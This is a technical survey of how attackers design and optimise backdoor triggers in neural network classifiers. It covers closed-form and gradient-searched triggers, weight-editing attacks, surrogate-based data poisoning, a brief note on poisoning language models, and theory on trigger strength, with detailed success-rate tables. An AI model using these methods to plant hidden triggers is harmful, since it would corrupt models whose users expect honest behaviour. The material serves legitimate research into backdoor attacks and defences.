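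Amgain and colleagues report results that support this explanation. They used the same one-line formula for 3 by 3 triggers on seven combinations of model and dataset, but left the rest of the network unchanged. The tampered chip monitored the neuron and forced the target label whenever the neuron responded. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images, none of which already belonged to the target class. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points and was the same to one decimal place with and without the tampered chip. If clean images had often activated the neuron, the chip would have forced wrong labels and lowered accuracy further, so almost all of the loss came from altering the neuron.

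For comparison, Cao and colleagues used a 2 by 2 universal perturbation, which had a success rate of 9.84%. Zeros, the default target class, make up almost exactly the same share of the standard MNIST test set (980 of 10,000 images).

### The cost of being selective

A small λ prevents accidental activations, but it also allows slight damage to the trigger to disable the backdoor. In the 3 by 3 example, the absolute weights add up to 3.7. If every pixel moves away from its limit by d, the distance is 3.7d, which reaches 0.1 at d = 0.027, or about 7 grey levels on the 255-point scale. If the trigger's blacks were at 7 and its whites at 248, a person would see almost no difference, but the neuron would output zero.

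Some changes do less harm. Brightening the whole patch changes only the three black pixels, because the white ones are already at their maximum, and the neuron still responds until the shift reaches about 20 levels. Darkening the patch changes the six white pixels, and the neuron stops responding at about 11 levels. The centre pixel alone can change by 28 levels before the neuron stops responding, because the other pixels still match perfectly.

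The tolerance also depends on the input's units. If the filter operates on ImageNet-normalised red values, a change of one grey level becomes more than four times as large. With the same weights and λ = 0.1, the tolerance for a change in every pixel falls from 7 grey levels to about 1.6.

Random noise is particularly damaging because every trigger pixel is at its minimum or maximum value. Clipping removes any noise that would push a pixel past that limit, so the remaining errors all add to the distance and can't cancel each other out. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels would reduce the example neuron's output from 0.1 to about 0.04 on average. Later layers might still amplify this weaker signal enough to decide the label. At a standard deviation of about 17 levels, the average distance reaches λ, and the neuron often outputs zero.

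An attacker can make the switch more tolerant by raising λ. The table shows what the trade-off would be for a 16-pixel trigger with weights of 1 or −1 if images were random static.

| λ | Change in every pixel that silences the neuron | Chance that a random patch activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 grey levels | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 | 16 grey levels | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 32 grey levels | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
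| 4 | 64 grey levels | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Accidental activations can be more common in real images than in these figures, where allowing a change of 32 levels produces only three in a billion patches. When Cao and colleagues raised λ on MNIST, testing values up to about 2, the attack success rate stayed high, but clean accuracy fell once λ passed a threshold, because clean images also activated the path and received the target label. The fall is probably sudden on digits, because so many images contain the same plain black patches. Once λ exceeds the distance between a black patch and the trigger, nearly all of these images can activate the neuron.

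### Noise, compression and printing

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Amgain and colleagues tested whether their triggers survive noise, compression or printing. Their success rates apply to triggers that reach the model with the exact pixel values the attacker intended.

A strict switch may not survive compression or printing. JPEG compression tends to discard fine detail, which makes up almost all of a small patch of black and white pixels. If the trigger is printed and photographed, the ink, lighting or camera can turn black into dark grey. If the blacks in the 3 by 3 example become 0.1 and the whites 0.9, the distance is 0.37, and a neuron with λ = 0.1 outputs zero. The attacker could allow for this by raising λ above 0.37, but the neuron would then activate by accident more often.

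Moving the trigger can also break the match. Cao and colleagues successfully tested a moved trigger on their default digit classifier, whose first filter moves one pixel at a time. The filters in the first layer of a standard ResNet-50 move two pixels at a time, so a trigger shifted by one pixel no longer lines up with any filter position. In a fully connected network, the switch neuron has non-zero weights only at the trigger's original location, so a trigger placed entirely outside that location has no effect on the neuron.

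Researchers have tested altered triggers on other backdoored classifiers. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports experiments that moved the trigger or changed its pixel value from the original 128, and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) describes similar tests. In both, the attack success rate was sensitive to the trigger's location and appearance. These results don't show how much change a switch neuron would tolerate, because that depends on its weights and on λ.

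Some poisoned models respond better to a trigger that differs from the one in their training data. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* notes that an attacker can train a model with a faint pattern and later use a fully visible version to increase the success rate. An attacker can't strengthen a switch neuron's trigger in this way, because it is already as strong as the valid range allows.

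## How are triggers found for neurons deeper in the network?

Beyond the first layer, the best value for one pixel can depend on the others, so the one-line formula no longer works and attackers usually use gradient ascent. The gradient gives a slope for each pixel, which is how fast the activation rises as that pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. The search changes each pixel's brightness slightly according to its slope, recalculates the slopes and repeats.

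Suppose a trigger has two pixels, δ₁ and δ₂, each between 0 and 1, and a second-layer neuron has a total of max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 1) − 0.4δ₁. When both pixels are 0.7, the total is 0.12 and its slopes with respect to δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.6 and 1. A step of size 0.1 along these slopes moves the pixels to 0.76 and 0.80 and raises the total to 0.256. Further steps lead to two white pixels and the highest possible total, 0.6. But if both pixels start at 0.2, the slopes are −0.4 and 0, so the search darkens the first pixel and stops at a total of 0.

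### An early gradient search

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker who has a trained model, but none of its training or test data, can create a backdoor trigger by gradient search. The attacker chooses a mask, such as the outline of a logo, and a neuron in an internal layer. The search then finds pixel values within the mask that activate the neuron strongly. The attacker retrains the layers after that neuron so that strong activation leads to the target class.

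Some neurons hardly responded however long the search ran, so Liu and colleagues chose the neuron with the largest sum of absolute incoming weights. They wanted a neuron strongly connected to the masked region, but this sum measures only the neuron's connection to the preceding layer and doesn't depend on the mask.

In a test on a face-recognition network, the trigger search raised the activation of the neuron chosen by the rule from 0 to 107.06, but left a randomly selected neuron at 0. The backdoor built with the chosen neuron succeeded on 91.6% of triggered images, compared with 47.4% for the one built with the random neuron. The test compared only two neurons, and the random one may have been a ReLU neuron with a negative total, in which case all its slopes were zero and the search had no direction to follow.

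If a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and t is the target activation, the search minimises

(t − a(x))²

The pixels inside the mask start at random values and all others start at zero. Multiplying the gradient by the mask at each step ensures that only the pixels inside the mask change.

In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a plain logo gives an activation of 0.1. The target is 100, but the search reaches only 10, which they consider large enough. The search therefore does not have to reach the target, which serves to keep pushing the activation up. In their face-recognition experiments, the activation reached between 95 and 129 for three differently shaped masks.

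The trigger search for this network took 12.7 minutes on a laptop. The whole attack took about 87 hours, mostly because the attacker had to make substitutes for the missing training data. For each person the network could recognise, a similar search produced an image that the network confidently assigned to that person.

The attack success rate averaged 96.58% across four classifiers (for faces, speech, age and sentence sentiment) on data from the models' original datasets. The backdoors added an average of 2.35% to the error on clean data.

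### Mask, size, transparency and layer

The face-recognition results varied widely with the design of the trigger. The original network had a clean accuracy of 78.0%.

| What varied | Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask shape | Square | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| | Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| | Watermark across the image | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Share of image covered | 4% | 55.2% | 71.5% |
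| | 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| | 10% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Transparency | 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% |
| | 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| | 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| | 0% | 72.0% | 98.8% |

These success rates are for people the network had learned to recognise. For strangers' faces, the rate was 100% in every setting except the two most transparent, where it was 91.0% and 98.7%. Strangers are probably easier because the network has no strong competing prediction for them.

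Transparency weakens the trigger by mixing it with the picture. At 70% transparency, a white trigger pixel (1) over a black picture pixel (0) becomes 0.3. The mixed value is always valid because it is a weighted average of two valid values, but it can be far from the value the search found. Liu and colleagues list the trigger in their main face-recognition test as 70% transparent, but their detailed results suggest that it was 30% transparent.

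The watermark probably did worse because of max pooling, a step that passes on only the highest activation in each small region. Liu and colleagues argue that neurons that respond to a thin, spread-out pattern are less likely to have the highest activation in their region.

Middle layers gave the best results. A neuron near the input receives only a small part of the image, so much of the trigger can't affect it. If the neuron is near the output, few layers remain for the attacker to retrain.

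Exciting more neurons lowered the success rate from 86.8% with one neuron to 81.3% with two and 53.4% with all the neurons in the layer, some of which were hard to excite.

### Why not use an ordinary logo or the output itself?

Many backdoors use a pattern chosen without looking at the model, like the yellow square on the stop signs. Liu and colleagues found that such patterns worked poorly for their attacker. An arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly, so retraining has to amplify many weak signals, which disturbs the model's normal behaviour.

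In one attempt, they looked for the neurons that responded most to a given logo and strengthened their connections to the output. Clean accuracy was 65% and the attack success rate was 64%, even though this attacker had part of the training data. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the logo, because they also changed the weights by a different method. Gu and colleagues' data-poisoning experiments show that arbitrary patterns can work well in other settings.

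It might seem simpler to search for a trigger that directly excites the output for the target class. Liu and colleagues compared this with exciting an internal neuron, using triggers of the same size and transparency:

| Neuron excited | Activation reached | Clean accuracy | Success on known faces | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 107.06 | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Output | 0.987 | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |

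They explain the difference by saying that the masked pixels may have too little influence on the output and that there are no later layers to retrain. The first reason doesn't fit this example well, because the search raised the output to 0.987, close to its target of 1, although everything outside the mask was set to zero. On a real photograph, the face also affects the output, and there are no later layers where the attacker can strengthen the trigger's effect.

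### Keeping the search in range

Liu and colleagues' published algorithm has no step that keeps pixels in range, so out-of-range pixels are clipped when the image is saved. For a deep neuron, this can do more than weaken the trigger, because the search adjusted the other pixels to work with the original value and they may work poorly with the clipped one.

An attacker can avoid this by enforcing the limits during the search. Suppose a pixel is at 0.95, the activation rises by 2 for every unit of brightness, and the step size is 0.1. An unrestricted step would add 0.2 and take the pixel to 1.15, above the limit of 1. The table compares three ways of handling this.

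| Method | Value after one step | Value after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.000 | Exactly 1 |
| Replace the pixel with a tanh formula | 0.952 | Approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| Subtract a penalty of 5 times the squared excess | 1.150 | 1.2 |

Clipping after each step is the most direct method. The pixel stays at 1 as long as brightening it would help. If changes elsewhere in the trigger reverse the slope to −2, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.8. In an unrestricted search, a pixel that had drifted to 4.0 would need 16 steps to reach 0.8. For a first-layer neuron, whose slopes have constant signs, clipping after each step leads to the closed-form trigger.

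The tanh method writes the pixel as

x = ½ + ½ tanh(z)

and searches over z, which can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x is always in range. The drawback is that x becomes less sensitive to z near a limit. In the example, plain gradient steps would take roughly 600 rounds to bring the pixel from 0.95 to within half a grey level of white, at which point rounding would make it exactly white. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as the widely used Adam, can be much faster.

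A penalty discourages invalid values without ruling them out. The pixel settles at 1.2, where the gain from brightening it further equals the added penalty. Doubling the penalty would halve the excess, but at this step size the pixel would jump back and forth between 1.05 and 1.15. The attacker would need smaller steps and would still have to clip the result.

Penalties are more useful for keeping a trigger faint. If the attacker subtracts 10 times the square of each pixel's change from the objective, a pixel with a slope of 2 changes by 0.1 and one with a slope of 6 changes by 0.3. The largest changes are therefore at the pixels where they have the most effect.

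### Choosing the trigger and weights together

Liu and colleagues' search maximises the neuron's activation on a blank background without accounting for how the neuron responds to clean images. A neuron that reaches an activation of 10 with the trigger is a poor basis for a backdoor if clean images often bring it to 9.

Hong and colleagues measure the separation between a neuron's activations on clean images and its activations on triggered images. They approximate each set of activations with a bell curve and calculate the area where the curves overlap. The separation is 1 minus this area, so it is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap.

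Suppose the clean activations average 1, the triggered ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The curves overlap by 0.32, so their separation is 0.68. Hong and colleagues aim for more than 0.99, which for curves of equal width requires averages at least 5.2 standard deviations apart. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't help, because it also makes the curves ten times as wide. Instead, the attacker has to strengthen the neuron's inputs that respond to the trigger relative to its other inputs.

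Hong and colleagues also optimise the trigger for separation in a variant they call a meet-in-the-middle attack, which leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. In the later, fully connected layers, they select the 3–10% of neurons with the largest separation and increase it. They describe the optimisation as joint, although they edit the remaining layers after the trigger has separated the activations.

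For a convolutional network trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, this attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of triggered images with four kinds of trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 91%. On a face-recognition network, the success rate was 99% and clean accuracy did not fall.

No training photograph had a recognisable face in a corner, so the face network learned to give little weight to the edges of the image. It responded so little to the corners that the researchers used only a watermark for it. In Liu and colleagues' face experiments, by contrast, the watermark was the least effective shape. The best mask therefore depends on which parts of the image the network uses.

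### Pushing an encoder in a chosen direction

By 2026, researchers were optimising triggers to shift a whole list of activations at once. Choudhary and colleagues divide an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the fully connected layers after it, which choose the label. They leave the encoder unchanged, find a trigger that shifts its features in a particular direction, and edit the later layers to respond to that shift.

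The direction is sparse, meaning that only a few features change. For ResNet-18, the attack uses 22 of 512. Choudhary and colleagues chose sparse directions because their proof that the edited weights are hard to detect relies on sparsity.

In the basic version, the attacker selects features at random and looks for a trigger that maximises

(average increase in the selected features) − (average squared change in the others)

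Suppose there are four features, the first two are selected, and a trigger changes the four by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Its score is 0.4 − 0.025 = 0.375. A trigger that changes them by 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and −0.8 changes the selected features more, but its score is only 0.6 − 0.82 = −0.22 because it also changes the other two much more.

The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image. A tanh formula keeps the change to each pixel value within 24 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting values can still fall outside that scale, so very bright or dark pixels may need clipping.

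Randomly selected features may include some that a faint trigger can hardly change. Choudhary and colleagues therefore used a more flexible version in their experiments. It maximises the total squared change across all features while discouraging changes that line up with the picture's existing features. It then expresses the features in a new set of axes, chosen so that the shift's direction is sparse.

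They averaged the results over ten runs. The last column gives the success rate of the same trigger on the unmodified model.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Success without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
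| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The trigger succeeded an average of 83% of the time across the nine rows with the backdoor and 7% without it, so most of the effect comes from the edited weights.

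The attack was much less dependable on traffic signs, where the success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points between runs. Choudhary and colleagues attribute such variation to differences in how far the trigger moves the features. They also note that more classes compete with the target in this dataset, which has 43 classes while the others have ten.

### A direction between two classes

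In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) choose a direction that the network has already learned in its latent space, the space of its internal activations. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, then takes the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary that best separates their activations. The attacker makes this direction sparse by keeping only its largest entries, then edits the weights to amplify activations along it.

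The trigger search comes last. It looks for a pattern that moves source-class images as far as possible in this direction, with several restrictions on its appearance:

- No pixel may change by more than 30 steps on the 255-point scale.
- A penalty on squared changes keeps the pattern faint.
- After each step, every value moves slightly towards zero, and the smallest become exactly zero.
- The search uses a grid with a quarter of the image's height and width. Enlarging this grid to full size smooths the pattern and leaves only a sixteenth as many values to choose.

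The limit of 30 steps applies only during the search. The attacker then halves each change in the pattern for ResNet-18 and doubles it for the vision transformer, so a change of 30 steps becomes 15 or 60.

In 16 tests with different combinations of model, dataset and class pair, the triggers succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, averaging 93%. The same triggers averaged 53% in models without the backdoor. In one test on blood-cell images, the success rate was 0% without the backdoor and 89% with it. But in a test on photographs, a trigger meant to make the model classify cars as trucks succeeded 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it, so that trigger is largely an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

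This overlap probably results from the choice of direction, because moving an image's activations from the source class towards the target class can change the label in any network that distinguishes the two. Choudhary and colleagues' directions have no such built-in link to the target. Their backdoor is also harder to achieve because it has to work on images from every other class, whereas Eggen and colleagues measure success on a single source class.

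Eggen and colleagues also measured how making the trigger fainter affected its success rate in a ResNet-18 trained on images of blood cells. The rate was 100% with no penalty, 96.4% with a penalty weight of 15, 78.9% at 25 and 35.2% at 30.

Stronger weight edits can make up for a weaker trigger, up to a point. At the usual penalty of 15, raising the edit strength from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 23.9% to 96.9% with no loss of clean accuracy. At a strength of 1, every attack succeeded, but clean accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 80.7%.

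### Data and access

All of these attackers can read and change the model's weights, but they need different amounts of data.

| Method | Data needed | Other requirements | Limit on trigger values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form trigger (Cao and colleagues) | None | A first-layer neuron | Valid range, built into the formula |
| Liu and colleagues | No original data | Substitute training images and retraining | None in the published search |
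| Hong and colleagues | 50–250 sample images | Editing the later layers | Depends on the pattern |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Clean sample images | Fully connected layers after the encoder | Change of at most 24 steps |
| Eggen and colleagues | Images from the source and target classes, with at most 500 for the trigger search | An extra layer during training, later merged into the output layer | Change of at most 30 steps before scaling |

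In Eggen and colleagues' method, the attacker can calculate the trigger without the full training set. However, the extra layer must be in place before training, so the method is better suited to a company that trains models for customers than to someone who downloads a finished model.

The sample images are used mainly to show how the network responds to ordinary inputs, and a small number can be enough. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Hong and colleagues' edited models reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, while data poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images for a comparable result.

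## Is a stronger trigger better when the attacker can only poison training data?

An attacker who can only poison training data can't use the one-line formula or a gradient search on the finished model, because the victim has not yet trained it. The trained weights will also depend on the trigger the attacker chooses.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, describe the attacker's task as a problem with two levels. The outer level chooses the trigger, and the inner level is the victim's training:

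choose δ and m to minimise Σ L(f_w(x + δm), t)

where w is the θ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(x), y)

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the desired label. The outer sum runs over the attacker's sample images, and t is the target class. The inner sum runs over the victim's training set, including the poisoned examples. Those examples contain the trigger, so changing δ or m also changes w.

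Solving this exactly with a 200-step search would require at least 200 complete training runs, and the attacker would have to know the victim's architecture and training settings. Gao and colleagues instead train one model on clean data and use it as a surrogate model in place of f_w. Its parameters stay fixed, so the inner level disappears and an ordinary gradient search is enough.

The simplified problem is to find a universal adversarial perturbation that pushes all images towards the target class, and it no longer involves any poisoned examples. The attacker is guessing that if one model trained on clean data already links a pattern weakly to the target class, another model will easily learn that pattern as a trigger.

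### A faint trigger on a few pixels

Gao and colleagues limit how many pixels the trigger may change and by how much. On CIFAR-10, they allow changes to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, by at most 8 steps on the 255-point scale. On photographs of 20 people from the face dataset VGGFace2, they allow changes to 1,600 of 16,384 pixels. The search keeps the pixels with the largest slopes.

The table gives attack success rates for three ways of choosing a trigger under the same limits, with 1% of the training images poisoned.

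| Dataset | Model | Random pattern | Random positions, optimised values | Optimised positions and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2.87% | 88.49% | 97.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1.48% | 66.44% | 91.22% |
| VGGFace2 | ResNet-18 | 1.74% | 27.79% | 96.21% |
| VGGFace2 | VGG-16 | 4.63% | 41.68% | 96.37% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in all four cases. Choosing the positions mattered most on the larger face images, where a random mask is more likely to miss the informative areas. The optimised pixels tended to lie where the target object usually appears. When the target class was aeroplanes, for example, they followed the fuselage and wings. The trigger therefore seems to work partly by imitating the target class.

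The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate. A surrogate trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data classified only 70.65% of clean images correctly, but its trigger succeeded on 97.10% of images in the victim's model. With a twentieth of the data, the success rate dropped to 65.44%. The attack also worked well when the surrogate and victim had different architectures, although all four architectures tested came from the ResNet and VGG families.

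Surrogates are less dependable in some other settings. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) examines which training examples to poison in language models, a choice separate from the trigger. For two of the three backdoor behaviours tested, sets chosen using LLaMA-3-8B as the surrogate often beat random sets on nine other models. For the third, results varied, and the attacker often had to choose a new set for each model.

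### Making triggered images look alike to the model

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, use a surrogate differently. Their method, Eminence, blends a pattern into the picture:

x′ = (1 − a)x + aδ

The attacker searches for a pattern that gives all triggered images similar features in the surrogate model, whatever the images show. The search does not use the target class. If the victim's model also gives triggered images nearly the same features, it can learn how to label all of them from a few poisoned examples.

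Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training data, which is five images for CIFAR-10. Across three datasets, attack success rates ranged from 94.3% to 100% for convolutional networks and from 87.4% to 100% for transformers. The lower rates for transformers came mainly from tests with a ResNet-34 surrogate.

They attribute this to triggered images ending up in a sparsely populated region between the classes, where a few labels can move the model's decision boundary a long way. The proof assumes that the centre of the triggered group lies nearly midway between every pair of class averages, which is most of what had to be proved. Some results also contradict the claim that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5%. Convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 would not normally do so much damage, so something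 else may have contributed to the loss.

Success increased with trigger strength in both methods. Feng and colleagues raised the blending weight a from 0.05 to 0.2, and Gao and colleagues raised the limit per pixel from 4 to 20 steps. But each increase applied to both the training and test images, so these experiments can't show which made the difference.

### What a linear model learns from a trigger

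Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, distinguish a trigger's strength in the training data from its strength at test time. Circumstances may limit the test strength, as with the size of a sticker on a road sign, but the attacker can choose a different strength for the training data. They ask which training strength is best when the test strength is fixed.

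They model the data as a Gaussian mixture. Each example is a list of p numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two classes form clouds of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ, with a bell-curve distribution in every direction. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each example and relabels it +1. The direction v has length 1, so α is the training strength.

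The victim trains a linear classifier with weights θ. It gives an input x the score θ·x and assigns class +1 if the score is positive. Training also penalises large weights. Two quantities describe the result:

- The trigger alignment, v·θ, is how much one unit of trigger raises the score.
- The benign alignment, μ·θ, is the average score of clean examples from class +1.

By symmetry, clean examples from class −1 have an average score of −μ·θ. Adding a trigger of strength s changes this average to s(v·θ) − μ·θ. If the new average is positive, the attack succeeds on more than half of these examples.

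For a classifier trained with squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between score and label, Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment is approximately

Aα/(B + Cα²)

The positive numbers A, B and C depend on the data, the poisoned fraction and the penalty on weights, but not on α. The approximation becomes exact as the numbers of features and training examples grow together.

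Dividing the numerator and denominator by α gives A/(B/α + Cα). The two terms in the denominator always have the product BC, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The alignment is therefore greatest when B/α = Cα, so α = √(B/C).

With A = 1.5, B = 4 and C = 1, the peak is at α = 2. These values are possible when the attacker poisons a fifth of the training set, and the corresponding benign alignment is (4/3 + α²/2)/(4 + α²). The last two columns give the average score of triggered examples from class −1.

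| Training strength α | Trigger alignment | Benign alignment | Score at test strength 2 | Score at test strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.49 | −0.14 | 0.92 |

If the test strength stays at 2, increasing the training strength from 2 to 8 makes the attack fail on most inputs. But if the attacker can use the same strength in training and at test time, the score keeps rising as that strength increases.

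The decline occurs because extra weight on the trigger no longer lowers the training loss once the poisoned examples have the right score. At α = 8, a trigger alignment of 0.18 already adds 1.41 to the score of a poisoned training example, bringing the average score to 0.92, close to the label of 1. At test time, a trigger of strength 2 adds only 0.35. A weaker training trigger needs more weight per unit to have the same effect, and this extra weight helps the attacker at test time. But if the training trigger is too weak, the poisoned examples are hard to distinguish from ordinary members of class −1, and the model learns little from them.

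Poisoning fewer examples moves the peak to a higher strength. If the attacker in this example poisoned 5% of the training set instead of 20%, the best α for trigger alignment would be about 3.8.

### Why clean accuracy rises

At α = 0, the poisoned examples are members of class −1 with the wrong label, and they pull the classifier away from the direction that separates the classes. As α grows, the classifier can fit them by putting weight on the trigger, so they interfere less with what it learns from clean data. In the table, the benign alignment rises from 0.34 towards 0.5, its value without the poisoned examples.

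Clean accuracy depends on the average score relative to the spread of scores within a class. It equals Φ(h/σ), where h is the benign alignment, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A higher benign alignment therefore does not always mean higher accuracy. For instance, doubling all the weights would double h without changing any predicted label.

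Part of this spread grows in proportion to h. Another part comes from random errors in the weights, because the classifier estimates many weights from a limited number of examples. Flynn and colleagues show that accuracy depends on benign alignment because of this noise. If σ² = h² + 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from estimation errors, raising h from 0.33 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 76.6% to 80.1%. Without the 0.1, accuracy would be 84.1% at both values of h.

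The noise is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training examples. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 experiment this ratio is 0.32, and they calculate that estimation noise accounts for 19.67% of the variance of the scores. Older analyses that assume far more examples than features do not account for this noise.

### Why quiet directions are the most damaging

The more clean examples vary along v, the more random variation any weight in that direction adds to their scores, and the smaller training keeps that weight. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the most damaging v is the direction in which the data vary least.

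In the formula, A and C are both proportional to

g = 1/(λ + τs²)

where s² is the variance along v, λ is the strength of the penalty on weights and τ is a constant that does not depend on the trigger. (This simple form holds when v is one of the data's principal directions.) Lower variance increases g. In the example, doubling g would raise the highest trigger alignment from 0.38 to 0.53 and move the peak from α = 2 to about 1.4. An attacker who chooses a quieter direction therefore gets a larger effect from a weaker training trigger.

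The analysis assumes that v is almost perpendicular to the direction separating the classes, even after allowing for the shape of the data. This is reasonable for an arbitrary corner patch, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It is less plausible for Gao and colleagues' triggers, because their search pushes them towards the target class.

### Tests on photographs

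Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the aeroplane and car images from CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2 by 2 pixel patch in the top left corner, varied α from 0 to 1.5 and fixed the test strength at 0.5. A strength of 0.5 raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 steps on the 255-point scale, and a strength of 1.5 raises each by about 110.

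They trained a ResNet-18 on 25 splits of the data. On average, clean accuracy rose with α, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. In a separate test of 20 trigger directions at equal strength, attack success was highest in the directions along which the images varied least. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, followed the same patterns and closely matched the theoretical curves.

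| Finding | Proved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger's effect peaks at a finite training strength | Exact position for squared loss; existence of a peak for logistic and similar losses | Logistic regression and ResNet-18 |
| Clean accuracy rises with training strength | Steady rise in benign alignment for squared loss; weaker results for other losses | Logistic regression and ResNet-18 |
| The lowest-variance direction is the most damaging | Squared loss | Logistic regression and ResNet-18 |

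All the proofs concern Gaussian data and linear classifiers. The ResNet results are encouraging, but they cover one architecture and one pair of classes.

### When stronger is better

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that bounds on a poisoned model's errors, for both clean and triggered inputs, shrink as the trigger gets larger. But it assumes the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time, as in the last column of the example table. A larger trigger then moves triggered inputs further from clean ones, so the model can handle the two groups separately.

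For Gaussian data, Wang and colleagues also found that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. In that direction, the squared length of the trigger has to grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of training examples for the attack to meet their definition of success. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction is enough once the training set is large.

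They tested how the size of the change affects success by replacing a corner patch with a single grey value and poisoning 5% of the data. As the value rose from 1 to 30 on the 255-point scale, success rose from 72% to 99% on MNIST and from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is easier to interpret because the corners of those images are usually black, so the value is the size of the change. In a colour photograph with a bright corner, a patch of value 1 is a larger change than a patch of value 30. The test also stops at 30, so it doesn't show what happens near white.

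Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if its feature vector is long enough. For one type of linear classifier, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and plausible values for the other quantities, the formula requires a poisoned example about 100 times as long as the longest clean one, which an interface that checks feature limits would normally reject. In experiments, much smaller examples achieved 100% success, so the proof greatly overstates the necessary length. As in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the test trigger grows with the training trigger.

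### The largest valid values can be the wrong choice

If a first-layer neuron's weights are fixed, moving a trigger value towards the correct end of its valid range never lowers the neuron's activation. In data poisoning, however, the model learns its weights from data containing the trigger. If the attacker can use only a faint trigger later, training with the largest valid values may teach the model to put too little weight on the trigger for the faint version to work.

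With the corner patch used by Flynn and colleagues, attack success can peak within the valid range. Turning all 12 colour values of a black corner up to white gives a strength of √12, or about 3.5, but attack success began to fall before α reached 1.5. If √(B/C) is greater than the largest strength the range allows, the peak lies outside the range and the strongest valid trigger is still best for trigger alignment.

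*Checkerboard*, whose attack changes pixels but not labels, reports that a stronger training trigger helped on a 100-class subset of ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a test strength of 10 steps per pixel, success was 95.92% with a training strength of 4 steps and 95.72% with 10. On the ImageNet subset, with a test strength of 24 steps, raising the training strength from 12 to 16 steps increased success from 89.21% to 98.14%.

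The pattern made a much larger difference. *Checkerboard* compares several triggers that all change every pixel by up to 10 steps, again with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel randomly lighter or darker | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

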